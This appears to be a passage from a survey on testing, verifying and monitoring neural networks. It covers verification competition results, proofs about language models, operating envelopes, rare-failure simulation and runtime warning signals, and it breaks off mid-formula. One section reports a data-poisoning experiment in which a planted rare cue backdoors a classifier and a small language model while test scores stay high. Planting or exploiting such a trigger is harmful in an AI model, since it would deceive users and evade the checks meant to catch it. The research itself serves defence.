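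Goodloe explains that collision avoidance was a good case to start with because engineers already knew how to build it by conventional means, so they could write down what the network should do. The network's five inputs also have physical meanings, so a region can be a whole class of encounters instead of the neighbourhood of one example.

The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Unlike a low accuracy score, a counterexample gives the developer a specific input to investigate.

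### What the yearly competition shows

VNN-COMP has compared verification programs every year since 2020. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven programs on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs) and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them.

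It won again in 2026, against 12 others. The regular track had grown to 24 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the sets that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
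| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The program settled every property of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the properties of vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformers, which share their basic design with language models, contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU. Memory is also a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification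 with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that standard bound-propagation programs must keep all the weights and line coefficients on one GPU, and adapts methods from large-scale training to spread them across several.

The 94% is a poor guide to the share of useful properties that a developer could hope to prove. Nearly a third of the instances concern the tiny sentence filters, and without them the figure is 91%. The people who propose a set of problems also choose its regions and time limits, and they often discard instances that are too easy or have an obvious counterexample. The results for the traffic-sign networks may be the most sobering, because no program proved any of their 45 properties.

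A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 instances solved and no wrong answers. False proofs can be hard to catch. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the overall winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues note that the vision-transformer set is badly suited to exposing errors because its designers had removed most instances with counterexamples.

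Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently on another computer. A longer-term aim of the competition is to make programs output proofs that a separate checker can verify.

### How much of real use a proved region covers

The main objection is that the regions usually cover small changes to the pixels of known images, while systems in use fail because of snow, unfamiliar objects or new kinds of users. In one set of competition problems about recognising objects indoors, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that simple image perturbations often can't describe a real shift such as a change in the weather.

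The operational profile makes the objection precise. Suppose that proofs show the network to be correct throughout a region $R$. Failures can then occur only outside $R$, so the failure rate obeys

$$\lambda \le 1 - \int_R Op(x)\,dx$$

where the integral is the probability that the next input falls inside $R$. If $R$ covers 99.9% of use, the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and no test driving is needed to show it. But if $R$ consists of tiny neighbourhoods around a million stored photographs, tomorrow's camera frames will almost certainly fall outside all of them. The integral is then practically zero, and the bound permits any failure rate at all.

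Enlarging the neighbourhoods greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, even for networks trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even this larger region does not include changes such as snow in the image.

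Pixel changes get so much attention partly because they are easy to specify. Goodloe says that many research groups verify the same properties because few usable specifications are known. Local robustness can be specified without defining what a pedestrian is, but a proof of it, like the consistency checks described earlier, can't show that the network's original answer was correct.

#### Regions defined by generative models

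One approach is to use a second network, called a generator, to define the region. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, and varying those numbers changes the image in ways that would be too complex to specify pixel by pixel. Connecting the generator to the network under test makes one larger network with very few inputs, and a verification program can cover a whole range of those inputs.

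VNN-COMP 2026 included several examples. In one, the generator slanted handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 properties and refuted the rest. In another, the generator took one number for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings, and produced the view from a car's camera. Each property required a second network's estimate of the distance to stay close to the distance requested. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. In a third, a network steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Combined with a generator, it had four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties, each requiring the steering output to stay within a stated margin of that of a much simpler linear model.

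Using a generator answers the complaint that the regions mean nothing, but a theorem about generated fog applies to real fog only as far as the generator reproduces real fog accurately. The generator was trained on a collected dataset, which may differ from what the system encounters in use. Counterexamples are also ambiguous. When the estimated distance doesn't match the requested one, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place. Someone has to compare generated images with real ones to find out, so some of the work still has to be done by testing.

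#### Small controllers

Proof works better for networks that don't take images as input. A controller may take only a few measured quantities, such as speed and angle, so the region a proof covers can be the machine's entire operating range.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers common control tasks with two to six such quantities. Each network comes with a learned safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The program has to prove that every marked state respects the safety constraints and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together, these guarantee that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. In another set, the controller flies a small quadrotor, and the proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and has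 to keep falling until the craft settles. The program proved 68 of the 80 properties in that set and refuted the other 12.

These claims are about behaviour over time, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know than whether one photograph's label is stable. However, they depend on a model of the machine. In the quadrotor problems, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics, so the theorem does not cover a gust of wind that the approximation leaves out.

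#### The surrounding system

The alternative is to specify safe operation in terms of the other components, which Goodloe suggests may be possible even when nobody can say what a learned component should do. For example, engineers can easily require that an autopilot stay inside a permitted area, and conventional software can check the aircraft's position and hand over to a backup controller.

The perception contracts mentioned earlier have a similar logic. A typical theorem would be that if the estimated position is never off by more than half a metre, the car stays in its lane. Engineers can prove this about the steering and braking without examining any images. They must then estimate how often the error exceeds half a metre, using the statistical methods of the previous section, which have the same limits here. This is still a better question than whether the perception network is safe,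 because the answer is a number.

For vehicles and robots, proof seems most useful for showing that certain errors are harmless, so that testing can concentrate on the others.

### Large language models

Proofs about language models are difficult because of both the network and the region. The largest models are far too large for present methods, and according to the National Academies' report, scaling those methods up to give meaningful guarantees is not feasible. The better results so far are for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

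A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that the most likely next token of a 124-million-parameter language model stays the same when each of these numbers shifts by up to a small amount. They proved this for 98% of 50 text samples with shifts of up to 0.0005, 92% with shifts of up to 0.001, and 40% with shifts of up to 0.002.

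The two larger shifts are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so the regions contain no other text. If a user changes a single word, the certificate doesn't apply to the new sentence.

These are also not proofs in the strict sense. To cover the whole vocabulary, Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimated part of the possible error from 20 sampled shifts and doubled it for safety. They had multiplied it by 1.5 until a deliberate search for counterexamples overturned two of the certified results. A bound that needs no sampling exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate, so using it would certify much less.

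Other work analyses parts of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. The bounds are at their most accurate only when the numbers representing each token change by less than about 0.4% of their overall size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes one of the model's standard operations, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and then verifies a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on a specified list of 1,280 prompts. Running the model on every prompt in a list that short would be enough to establish its outputs, but the solver also verifies which internal connections the behaviour needs. The paper states that it does not aim to verify whole language models.

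A more practical possibility is to verify a small filter placed in front of a large model. VNN-COMP includes two such filters, one that recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network with 128 ReLUs classifies. The region for a sentence is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of machine-generated rewordings of it. α,β-CROWN proved that every point was classified correctly in 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and found a misclassified point in each of the other 662.

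These regions contain different sentences, which is an advance on shifting the embeddings of a single sentence. But a new rewording may fall outside the region, and a misclassified point inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The model that produces the embeddings also remains unverified.

Proofs about the surrounding system carry over more easily. If a language model can make payments, for example, a conventional program can refuse any above a set limit, and engineers can verify that program without knowing anything about the model. This rules out payments above the limit, but it doesn't help with bad medical advice or a misleading summary, because nobody knows how to write the property $\varphi$ for those.

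## Designed tests and simulation: mapping the operating envelope

Often nobody can write down the property to prove, or the region that matters is too large for a proof. Developers can still create chosen conditions, run the system in each one and record how often it does what it should. With enough of these measurements, they can map the operating envelope, then combine the map with an operational profile to forecast the failure rate.

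### Choosing what to test

To map the operating envelope, engineers first list the factors that might affect the system and the levels each can take. Car makers often draw this list as a branching tree, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends for covering the declared domain systematically. For a drone in an underground mine, *SCALOFT* (Proma et al., 2025) lists airflow, dust, light, methane, wall materials, and moving crew and machinery, each with several subdivisions. Engineers combine the levels into test conditions, remove the impossible ones, test the system in the rest, and record where it meets its requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues turn each row of the camera grid described earlier into a written requirement, which makes untested combinations easy to spot. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* also recommends testing at and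 beyond the edge of the declared domain to see how performance declines there.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Take a pedestrian detector and four factors with three levels each. There are $3^4 = 81$ full combinations, but only 54 pairs of levels, since four factors form six pairs and each pair of factors has nine combinations. These nine tests include every one of the 54:

| Test | Light | Weather | Street | Lens |
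| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Clear | City | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Suburb | Scratched |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Country | Wet |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Suburb | Wet |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Country | Clean |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | City | Scratched |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Country | Scratched |
| 8 | Night | Rain | City | Wet |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Suburb | Clean |

Testers call such a table a covering array. A test set's combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations it includes. Covering arrays eliminate more tests as factors are added. Twenty factors with five levels each have about 95 trillion full combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs.

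Testers of ordinary software can stop at pairs, or perhaps triples, because interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. It isn't clear that neural networks behave the same way. The nine tests above cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and they miss, for example, a scratched lens on a rainy night. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier uses of covering arrays in deep learning aimed for variety and did not try to predict how disturbances would combine. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, therefore judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes, not by coverage alone.

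Coverage also doesn't measure how often the detector fails. One photograph taken at night in fog covers that pair, but it gives only a single right or wrong result. By the $3/p$ rule, showing that the detector fails less than 1% of the time in each condition takes about 300 failure-free trials per condition, or over 24,000 for all 81.

### Combinations that were absent from training

The same counting can compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring how many of the combinations in one dataset are missing from another. If $U$ is the set of pairs that occur in use and $T$ the set that occurs in the training data, the share of pairs that are new to the network is

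$$\frac{|U \setminus T|}{|U|}$$

where $U \setminus T$ means the pairs in $U$ that are not in $T$. If the network meets 50 pairs in use and six of them never occurred in training, the share is 12%.

One application was to networks that find aircraft in overhead images of California. A network trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, but one trained in the north did not do worse in the south. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that the northern images included 98% of the combinations found in the south, while the southern images included only 88% of those found in the north. The measure correctly indicated which network would do worse in the other region, but this was only one comparison.

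In a more demanding test, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and then gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether that digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it had, and which of 25 regions it fell into when a second network compressed it to a few numbers. An image counted as unfamiliar if any two of its factor values never occurred together among the upright digits.

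| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of pairs that are new | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, unfamiliar images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The unfamiliar images were harder at every angle, so the method is good for picking out difficult test cases. It is much worse at forecasting how often the network will fail. The share of new pairs is 7% at both 15° and 75°, while accuracy falls from 95% to 20%, and the network gets most of the familiar images wrong too once they are rotated far enough.

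Cody and colleagues do report a measure that worsens steadily as accuracy falls, which is the share of *training* pairs missing from the rotated images. It rises from 4% to 28%. This would be an odd measure to rely on in general, because a car trained in all weathers and then used only on dry motorways by day would leave most of its training pairs unused, yet would probably drive better than average. Two of the four factors also depend on the correct digit, which is unknown for unlabelled images in use. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of these measures varies greatly between datasets.

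### Turning the map into a forecast

Weighting each condition's accuracy by its frequency, the method that worked for the simulated robot, turns the map into a forecast. Suppose a detector is right 98% of the time by day and 90% by night. A test set that is 80% daytime gives it a score of

$$0.8 \times 98\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 96.4\%$$

A delivery company that does only 40% of its driving by day should expect

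$$0.4 \times 98\% + 0.6 \times 90\% = 93.2\%$$

The error rate is almost twice as high, 6.8% instead of 3.6%. The forecast assumes that accuracy in each condition will be the same in use as in testing. If the company drives on unlit roads at night but the night tests took place under street lamps, 90% is the wrong accuracy to use for night driving, and reweighting won't correct it.

#### O'Brien's robot and pedestrians

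O'Brien and colleagues tested this arithmetic on a simulated robot that could fail in two ways. It could hit the obstacle (a harmful failure) or fail to reach its goal without hitting anything (a task failure). They forecast the two failure rates separately, as well as the success rate, which makes sense because a system that misses its goal 5% of the time is very different from one that crashes 5% of the time. The failure forecasts came within the same 2% as the success forecast, but all three were less accurate when some conditions were much more common than others. Smaller cells would help with that but would require more tests.

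O'Brien and colleagues also used the map to design a repair. The collisions all involved distant goals, so they capped the goal distance given to the network at about 38 inches. The robot then waited for the obstacle to pass before going on, and still usually reached the real goal. Collisions fell from 5.47% of runs to 0.007%, and successes rose from 90.35% to 95.19%. The researchers had not expected successes to rise, and they warn that safety functions of this kind won't usually have that effect.

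Describing a street takes far more than three numbers, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. O'Brien's 2022 thesis therefore starts with many recorded features of an image and ranks them by how much information each adds about the network's errors. For a pedestrian detector tested on dashcam images, this procedure selected three: brightness, the type of scene, and whether the pedestrian was in a safety-critical position. The thesis then forecasts the share of pedestrians the detector will find at other times of day, in larger and smaller groups, and in two datasets collected by other people. It compares these forecasts with simply assuming that the detector will match its average test performance. Another method in the thesis replaces the recorded features with the network's internal representation of unlabelled images, so it belongs with the label-free estimates covered later.

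#### Very small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate from unlabelled data how often inputs from each cell $i$ will occur. Call this $Op_i$.
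3. Sample random inputs within the cell and count how many the network gets wrong, which gives the cell's failure rate $\lambda_i$.
4. Add up the results, weighted by frequency:

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

In the main worked example, the inputs are points in a square, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The smallest distance between points with different labels is 0.004013, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. These are the results for this example and four other datasets:

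| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.53% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate more trustworthy than the test error because it draws on many more inputs. That is hard to accept for the sparse points. They assume that the data are a random sample of future use, in which case the test error already estimates the same quantity, so the tenfold gap between the two needs explaining. A likely cause is the cells that contain no labelled example. There, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct, so it counts the network as right almost everywhere that nobody has checked. The paper also gives an upper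 confidence bound of 0.490% for the main example, but applying its formula to its printed variance gives about 0.88%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

Images have a very large number of cells, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common cells. The high failure rate for photographs comes from adding random disturbances to the pixels, so it applies to real use only if cameras produce such disturbances.

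*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method by testing a random sample of cells, with trials on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images, lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. On the wheeled robot, it reduced average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

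### Letting the results choose the next test

In an evenly spaced grid, most tests fall on conditions where the system clearly works or clearly fails. Suppose a detector works in thin fog and fails in thick fog. Locating the boundary to within 1% of the range takes about 100 tests with an even grid, but only seven if engineers repeatedly test the midpoint of the interval that contains the boundary. Active learning extends this idea to many factors and irregular boundaries by using a statistical model to choose each new test.

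SYSAI, a NASA tool, maps a system's operating envelope in repeated rounds. It fits a quick-to-run statistical model to the runs made so far and uses it to predict the outcome in untested conditions. It then picks the new conditions that should improve the model most, favouring those near the predicted safety boundary, runs the real system there, and updates the model. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on the wing, inside the flight simulator X-Plane. A run was safe if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the runway's centre line.

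The network's developers had trained it on images from 9 in the morning. Success stayed high until about 1 in the afternoon and then dropped sharply, which He and colleagues attributed to the wing's shadow falling across the runway. They also placed a black square ten pixels wide over the image to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it badly disrupted the steering. A developer could use these results to add afternoon images to the training data, and an operator could check those parts of the lens before each trip.

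Such a map shows where the aircraft leaves the runway but not how often it will do so, which again depends on the operational profile. Someone also has to look at the individual failures. One unsuccessful run ended at the start of the runway because the simulated engine had run out of fuel, which had nothing to do with the network.

### Searching for rare failures

Some failures require an unlucky sequence of events, such as a sensor glitch just as another vehicle turns. Testing a grid of fixed conditions will probably miss them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to find such failures, and first applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

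In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, and it learns by trial and error which ones lead to a failure. It earns a reward for causing one and pays a penalty for using improbable disturbances. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the disturbances at each step and $p$ gives their probabilities, the program is looking for

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the system fails}$$

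Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the solution is the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Without the penalty, the program would tend to find absurd cases, such as five sensors breaking at once. Engineers get a concrete failure to study, but no failure rate, because the program doesn't add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure. If it finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor.

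Importance sampling does estimate the rate. The tester draws conditions from an artificial distribution $q$, in which dangerous ones are common, and corrects for this afterwards by weighting each failure by how much rarer its conditions are in real use:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

As before, $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

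Suppose blinding glare occurs on one trip in 10,000, and a car fails on 20% of those trips and on no others. Its true failure rate is 2 per 100,000 trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, the tester would expect 0.2 failures and most likely see none. If half the simulated trips have glare instead, about 1,000 of those 5,000 trips end in failure, and each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million trips to be as precise.

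The method works this well only if the tester already knows which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails on one in 100,000 trips without glare, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then 3 per 100,000. But the 5,000 simulated trips without glare have a 95% chance of showing no failure, so the estimate would usually stay near 2 per 100,000, and the tester couldn't tell from the results that a third of the failures were missing.

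A related method, multilevel splitting, needs less prior knowledge. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, such as getting close to another car and then getting closer still. A one-in-a-million failure might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. At 1,000 runs per step, that takes 6,000 runs. A million ordinary runs would produce one failure on average. Dong and colleagues used this method to measure failure rates within their cells.

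Published speed-ups vary widely. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported in 2018 that their adaptive sampling was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation in a motorway scenario. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulated traffic trained to create dangerous situations sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The speed-up depends heavily on how rare the failure is, so comparing these figures doesn't show which method is better.

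### When the simulator is wrong

All of these speed-ups apply only to finding failures in the simulator. If glare is ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimate in the example above is almost ten times too low, however many runs went into it. A search program makes this mismatch worse in one respect, because it steers tests toward anything that causes failures, including physics errors and badly rendered objects that no real car will meet. Hazards missing from the simulator are harder to notice, because no search can find a failure caused by wet leaves if the simulator has none.

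The taxiing network had a further advantage in its tests because its training images came from the same simulator. Good results in those tests are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle images from a real camera.

Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its fidelity can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing confirms it. The last condition seems the most useful, because a team can repeat a sample of simulated conditions on a test track and compare the success rates, including in conditions where the simulator predicted no trouble. Feng and colleagues narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by driving a real car on a real track among simulated vehicles. This removes doubts about the car's mechanics, but the simulated vehicles may still not behave like real drivers.

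### Do the conditions people name matter to a network?

The factors so far have mostly been things that people notice, such as fog, darkness and dirt. Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York, argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that this is a mistake, because a network receives arrays of numbers and may divide the world up quite differently from an engineer. Fog might be easy for it, while something no person would think to list might be hard. In their example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. Adding more weather conditions to the test plan would cover a few more cases but not remove the mismatch, and completing the plan could create false confidence.

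They propose that engineers use the human description to design the network, then examine the trained network to find out which conditions it actually handles. Gaps between the two would guide the design of monitors and other safeguards, with retraining only where a gap is serious and nothing else will fix it. They are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal picture into terms a safety engineer can use, and each round of retraining might change that picture.

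The digit experiment gives them some support. Cody and colleagues cite it against earlier critics who said that coverage has no relation to test error. But in their first trials, which used only the digit, the loop and the amount of ink, they found no relation either. They found one only after adding regions computed by a second network. The human-chosen factors still contributed. At 45°, sorting images by region alone gave groups with 55% and 39% accuracy, while combining all the factors widened the gap to 49% and 18%.

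Developers can also check whether a named factor matters before relying on it, as O'Brien's ranking does. Lanus and colleagues compared aircraft detectors whose training data included or left out particular conditions. Including the condition in training made a clear difference for landscape type, time of day and image resolution. The evidence for season was mixed, and they found no clear effect of camera angle. Such tests can remove useless factors from a list but can't identify factors missing from it.

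The taxiing aircraft is perhaps the best reply to the York objection. Nobody had listed the shadow of the aircraft's own wing as a factor, but testing at different hours exposed the problem because the shadow moves with the sun. Varying a factor that people chose can reveal problems the factor doesn't describe. Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee better results, either. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests which activate more of a network's internal units don't necessarily find more defects. The objection therefore seems right about what a completed grid can prove, but less persuasive as a reason to put less effort into filling one in.

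### The "competence envelope"

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proposed a stricter kind of envelope. They describe operating conditions by four kinds of stress: drift in the data, scarcity of training data, contamination by errors or attackers, and degraded hardware. At each point $\omega$ in this space, the system has a reliability $R$ and an explanation fidelity $F$. The competence envelope is the set of points where both are high enough:

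$$C = \{\omega : R(\omega) \ge r_0 \text{ and } F(\omega) \ge f_0\}$$

An explanation here is a profile of how strongly each input feature influences the output. In the experiments, fidelity means how closely this profile matches a reference profile recorded under normal conditions. Fidelity therefore measures whether the model still decides in the same way, not whether it decides for good reasons.

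Reliability is measured by coverage, the share of later cases in which a set of possible answers contains the correct one. Developers first adjust the size of the set on held-out data so that it contains the correct answer 90% of the time. Coverage is a weaker requirement than accuracy. One model, trained on only 300 examples, had 91% coverage and 72% accuracy.

#### What the theorems establish

The existence result shows that the envelope always includes some neighbourhood of normal conditions, provided that the coverage guarantee holds under normal conditions and both measures change continuously as conditions change. This is not very surprising given those assumptions. Fidelity is perfect at the reference point by construction, and the developers have set coverage to the required level there, so a small enough change should leave both acceptable if there is any slack. The theorem gives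 no minimum size, so the envelope could be too small to be useful. Continuity may also fail in practice, as the taxiing network's sharp drop after 1 pm suggests.

The result also implies that if more stress never improves either measure, moving outwards from normal conditions in any direction crosses the envelope's boundary only once, at the point where the first of the two measures fails. Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed this numerically on an example they constructed for the purpose, but this doesn't show that real systems meet the condition.

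Their main theorem is about the limits of testing. Suppose two models are identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. They produce the same outputs on every test, so no score based on those outputs can distinguish them, but they behave differently once the feature appears in use. This is a precise version of the problem of the empty cell, and it applies equally whether the feature is a secret trigger planted by an attacker or a sensor that becomes active only in an emergency.

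#### What the experiments found

The main experiment tested how well a model could predict which of 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels reporting on war people would forward most. A model trained on January's messages had 93% coverage that month and 82% by May, while its confident errors rose from 2% to 9%. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 barely affected coverage, but the distance between the model's explanation profile and the reference rose from 0.13 to 0.33, past the limit of 0.20. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. These results suggest that coverage and explanation distance detect different problems.

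Shakhovska and colleagues also conjectured that stresses would compound, so that two together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They tested scarce data together with corrupted labels on three datasets and found no such effect on prediction error, which they report as a failure of the strongest form of their hypothesis. If effects simply add up, mapping an operating envelope requires fewer combined tests, but this result covers only one pair of stresses.

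In another experiment, they planted a rare cue in the Telegram training data. An attacker could use the cue to make the model misread 88% of chosen messages, although coverage stayed at 90% and accuracy on matching test data rose. The explanation profile did shift as the attack got stronger. They repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and it succeeded almost every time. The explanation check did not reveal this attack either, because they ran the check on text without the cue. Their theorem shows that outputs on the test data are not enough, but it doesn't show that the proposed explanation check is enough.

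The experiments also don't show that the envelope can be mapped before a system is released. Shakhovska and colleagues note that the coverage guarantee no longer holds once the data have drifted, and they then report measured coverage instead. Measuring coverage requires labels for data from the new conditions. They could identify February as the edge of the Telegram envelope because they already had that month's labels.

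## Experiments on warning of failure one input at a time

When a system is in use, the correct answers usually arrive late or not at all. But the network produces numbers for every input, and some of them tend to differ when its answer is wrong. A runtime monitor can use these numbers to raise an alarm that sends a scan to a second radiologist or stops a robot. In experiments, such alarms catch some failures but miss many others, and when failures are rare, most of the alarms are false.

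### Three warning signals

The cheapest signal is the model's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier gives each category a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest probability is the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 84% of the answers it gives with 84% confidence are correct. Many networks are badly calibrated, but their confidence can still serve as a warning if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Two popular variants use the logits directly. One takes the largest logit, and the other takes the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is called the energy when its sign is reversed.

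Disagreement within an ensemble needs several networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Developers average their predictions and split the uncertainty of the average into two parts. Writing $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose two networks both give a photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, perhaps because it is blurred. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between the networks. If one network is certain of a cat and the other of a dog, the average is still 50–50, but the whole bit comes from disagreement. More training data should reduce the uncertainty that comes from disagreement, but not the uncertainty in the first case.

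Distance from the training examples is the third signal. Just before its last layer, a network has reduced the input to a list of numbers, its features. Developers record the features of the training examples, find the centre $\mu_c$ of each category $c$, and estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features $h$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre is

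$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature whose standard deviation is 2, an input 6 units from the nearest centre has $d = (6/2)^2 = 9$. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

### From a signal to a decision

In selective prediction, the model declines to answer when the signal crosses a threshold. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it declines the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, and 70 of the errors are among them, it answers the other 800 with 30 errors. The error rate among its answers, called the selective risk, drops from 10% to 3.75%. Researchers call the share of cases answered "coverage", a term that has a different meaning in conformal prediction. Someone still has to deal with the 200 declined cases, so a strict threshold may just move the work elsewhere.

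Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that one kind of mistake stays below a chosen rate $\alpha$. For a classifier it goes like this:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability it gave the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take as the threshold $\hat q$ the one with rank

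$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

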